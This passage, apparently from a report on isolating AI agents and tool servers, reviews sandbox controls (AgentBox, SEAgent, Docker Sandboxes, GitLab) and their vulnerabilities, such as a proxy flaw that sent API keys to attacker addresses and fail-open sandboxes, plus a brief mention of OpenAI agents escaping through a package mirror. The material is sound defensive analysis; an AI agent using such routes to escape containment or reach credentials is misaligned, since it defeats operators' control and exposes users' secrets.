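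The sample is small, and the conditions were favourable. The researchers wrote the manifests for the ten security-challenge servers by hand, and a tester approved the specific permissions. Ordinary users may approve access to a whole home folder because it is quicker than choosing the right subfolder.

AgentBox added between about 90 and 430 milliseconds to the time a server took to start, excluding the time to download and install packages. After that, common operations took an average of 0.6 milliseconds longer on a Mac and 0.29 milliseconds longer on a Linux machine. Most users wouldn't notice this overhead beside the time a model takes to respond.

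AgentBox installs the server's package before it applies the network limits, so a malicious package could contact any address during installation. It also converts the permitted domain names into IP addresses when the server starts. Because several websites can share one IP address, the server may be able to contact a site the user never approved.

Rules about tool calls can catch some attacks that AgentBox misses. Ji and colleagues built SEAgent, which tracks how information moves between agents, tools and databases and can block a call or ask the user about it. None of the attacks in their benchmarks succeeded against it. But SEAgent can't monitor what a library does inside a permitted tool call, so a vulnerable parser would still need a sandbox.

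### When the controls have flaws

All these controls are themselves software and can have vulnerabilities. Docker Sandboxes, for example, combines a microVM, network limits, restricted folders and a credential proxy. By mid-November 2026, stack.watch listed 12 vulnerabilities in it for the year.

Six of the 12 flaws involved files, folders or paths shared with the host, three involved network limits, and two involved credentials. The last was in a service that could run as root on the host. None of the descriptions mentions a failure of the separation between the microVM's kernel and the host's. Most of the flaws were in parts designed to let something cross the boundary between the microVM and the host.

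INCIBE's *CVE-2026-18171* (2026) reports that when an operator attached a host folder as read-only, Docker Sandboxes applied that restriction only inside the microVM. The host software still allowed changes, and code in the sandbox could reach the folder by another path. One of the 12 flaws was in go-archive, a library for unpacking archives, so isolation software can have vulnerable dependencies too.

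The most serious of these flaws scored 9.4 and could let a sandbox on a Mac read or change files across the host. Security NEXT's *隔離実行環境「Docker Sandboxes」に複数脆弱性* (2026) reports that Docker fixed it in version 0.42.0. Docker advised anyone who couldn't upgrade to work on a private copy of the project and avoid adding writable host folders, which could reduce the risk by limiting what the sandbox shares with the host.

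A later flaw, CVE-2026-136998, exposed credentials that were never in the sandbox. It involved third-party kits, which are packaged agent configurations. When a developer approved a kit's use of a service such as GitHub or Anthropic, Docker Sandboxes recorded which addresses could receive the key. On later runs, it checked that the developer had approved the service but not that the address was unchanged. A malicious kit update could change the address, and the proxy would send the real key there.

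Peyton Kennedy of the security company Endor Labs found the flaw. Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998* points out that Docker had promised developers that their keys would never enter the sandbox. Docker kept that promise, but the proxy sent the key to the attacker from outside the sandbox.

Docker's advisory, reproduced in Intruder's *CVE-2026-136998* (2026), confirms the cause and lists versions from 0.43.0 up to but not including 0.55.0 as affected. The attack requires the developer to have approved the service earlier and then started the modified kit. These conditions help explain the moderate severity score of 5.6, although a stolen key could be very valuable.

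The flaw affected 13 services. PCQuest notes that the published findings don't confirm widespread exploitation and that the demonstration used a test key. However, past theft might be hard to find. SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026) reports that the security logs didn't show when the proxy had added a key to a request.

Saltzer and Schroeder warned about this kind of mistake in 1975. They wanted systems to check every access and distrusted designs that remember an earlier approval without updating it when something changes. Version 0.55.0 makes the proxy follow the approved addresses. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *请升级：Docker 沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响 OpenAI、GitHub 等 AI 服务*, the release also treats a credential setting with no approved address as missing. The proxy therefore no longer sends a key that has no approved address, as it could before.

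A control can also be absent without anyone noticing. GitLab runs its agents' jobs in a sandbox that limits file and network access, but by default, if the sandbox can't start, the job runs without it. The log shows a warning, but the job may otherwise succeed. GitLab 19.6 added a setting that makes such jobs fail instead. This is safer, though some jobs will fail until an administrator fixes their configuration. GitLab also warns that projects with custom images or setup scripts could supply their own version of the sandbox program, so the setting can't guarantee isolation for those projects.

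Other software may start programs outside the sandbox. Docker's MCP gateway launches tool servers in containers, but according to GitLab's advisory for CVE-2026-55887, a malicious image could gain access to the host's files and run code on the host as root. Docker fixed this in version 0.42.2 of the gateway.

### Services that extend the sandbox's reach

A network limit can work as designed and still leave a way out, as it did when OpenAI's agents escaped through a package mirror. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) argues that an attacker who takes over an allowed service also gains that service's connections.

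Operators often judge an allowed service by what data the sandbox could send to it, but they also need to consider what an attacker who controlled the service could do with it. GitLab advises operators to treat an internal service as if it were on the public internet whenever untrusted code can contact it.

For a package mirror, GitLab recommends blocking functions that a sandbox never needs, such as administration and access token renewal. The mirror should be able to connect only to the package registries it serves, so that an attacker who took it over could not reach most of the internet. GitLab also recommends alerts for unusual activity, which is easier to spot on a mirror than on a general server because a mirror's normal traffic is mostly small, successful downloads.

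These limits take work to maintain, and requests to a new registry will fail until someone adds it. But an operator only has to configure a mirror once for all the sandboxes behind it.

### Why layers help and when they fail together

Individual controls have flaws, so combining several is safer, provided that one mistake doesn't disable them all. In the AgentBound test, blocking network access stopped a malicious server from stealing a login key even when it could read the key. Restricting file access would have protected the key even if the network block had failed.

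Suppose that an attacker can get past each of two layers in 10% of deployments. If the failures are independent, the attacker gets past both in 1%. Now suppose that in 2% of deployments, a single kernel flaw defeats both layers. Each layer still fails in 10% of deployments overall, so it must fail for its own reasons in about 8.2% of the rest. The chance that both fail is then:

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.082² ≈ 2.7%

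Adding a third layer that depends on the same kernel reduces the risk only to about 2.1%, whereas three independent layers would reduce it to 0.1%. These rates are invented, but they show why adding more controls of the same kind soon stops helping.

In a container, the host's kernel enforces account permissions, capabilities, system-call filters, read-only folders and often the firewall. These restrictions block different actions, and a system-call filter may keep an attacker from reaching a kernel flaw. But an attacker who gains control of the kernel can usually get past all of them. A microVM avoids this problem if its own kernel enforces some of the restrictions and software on the host enforces the important ones.

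Controls can also fail together when they depend on the same program or setting. GitLab's file and network limits both disappear when the sandbox fails to start. In Docker Sandboxes, the proxy on the host handles both outgoing traffic and credentials, so a mistake there can weaken two of the product's five layers. In the case of the credential flaw, the logs recorded the connection to the attacker's server as allowed, so the network limit hadn't stopped it either.

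A layer may also block only some routes to the same target. According to Docker (2026), an optional isolation feature in Docker Desktop protected against one container escape, CVE-2024-21626, when the attack came from a malicious image. The feature didn't protect against CVE-2025-9074, which let a container contact Docker's control interface over an internal network.

Permissions on a cloud key are a particularly useful layer of defense because the cloud service enforces them on its own machines. If a key can read only one storage folder, an attacker who controls the sandbox, the proxy and the host still can't use that key to read any other folder.
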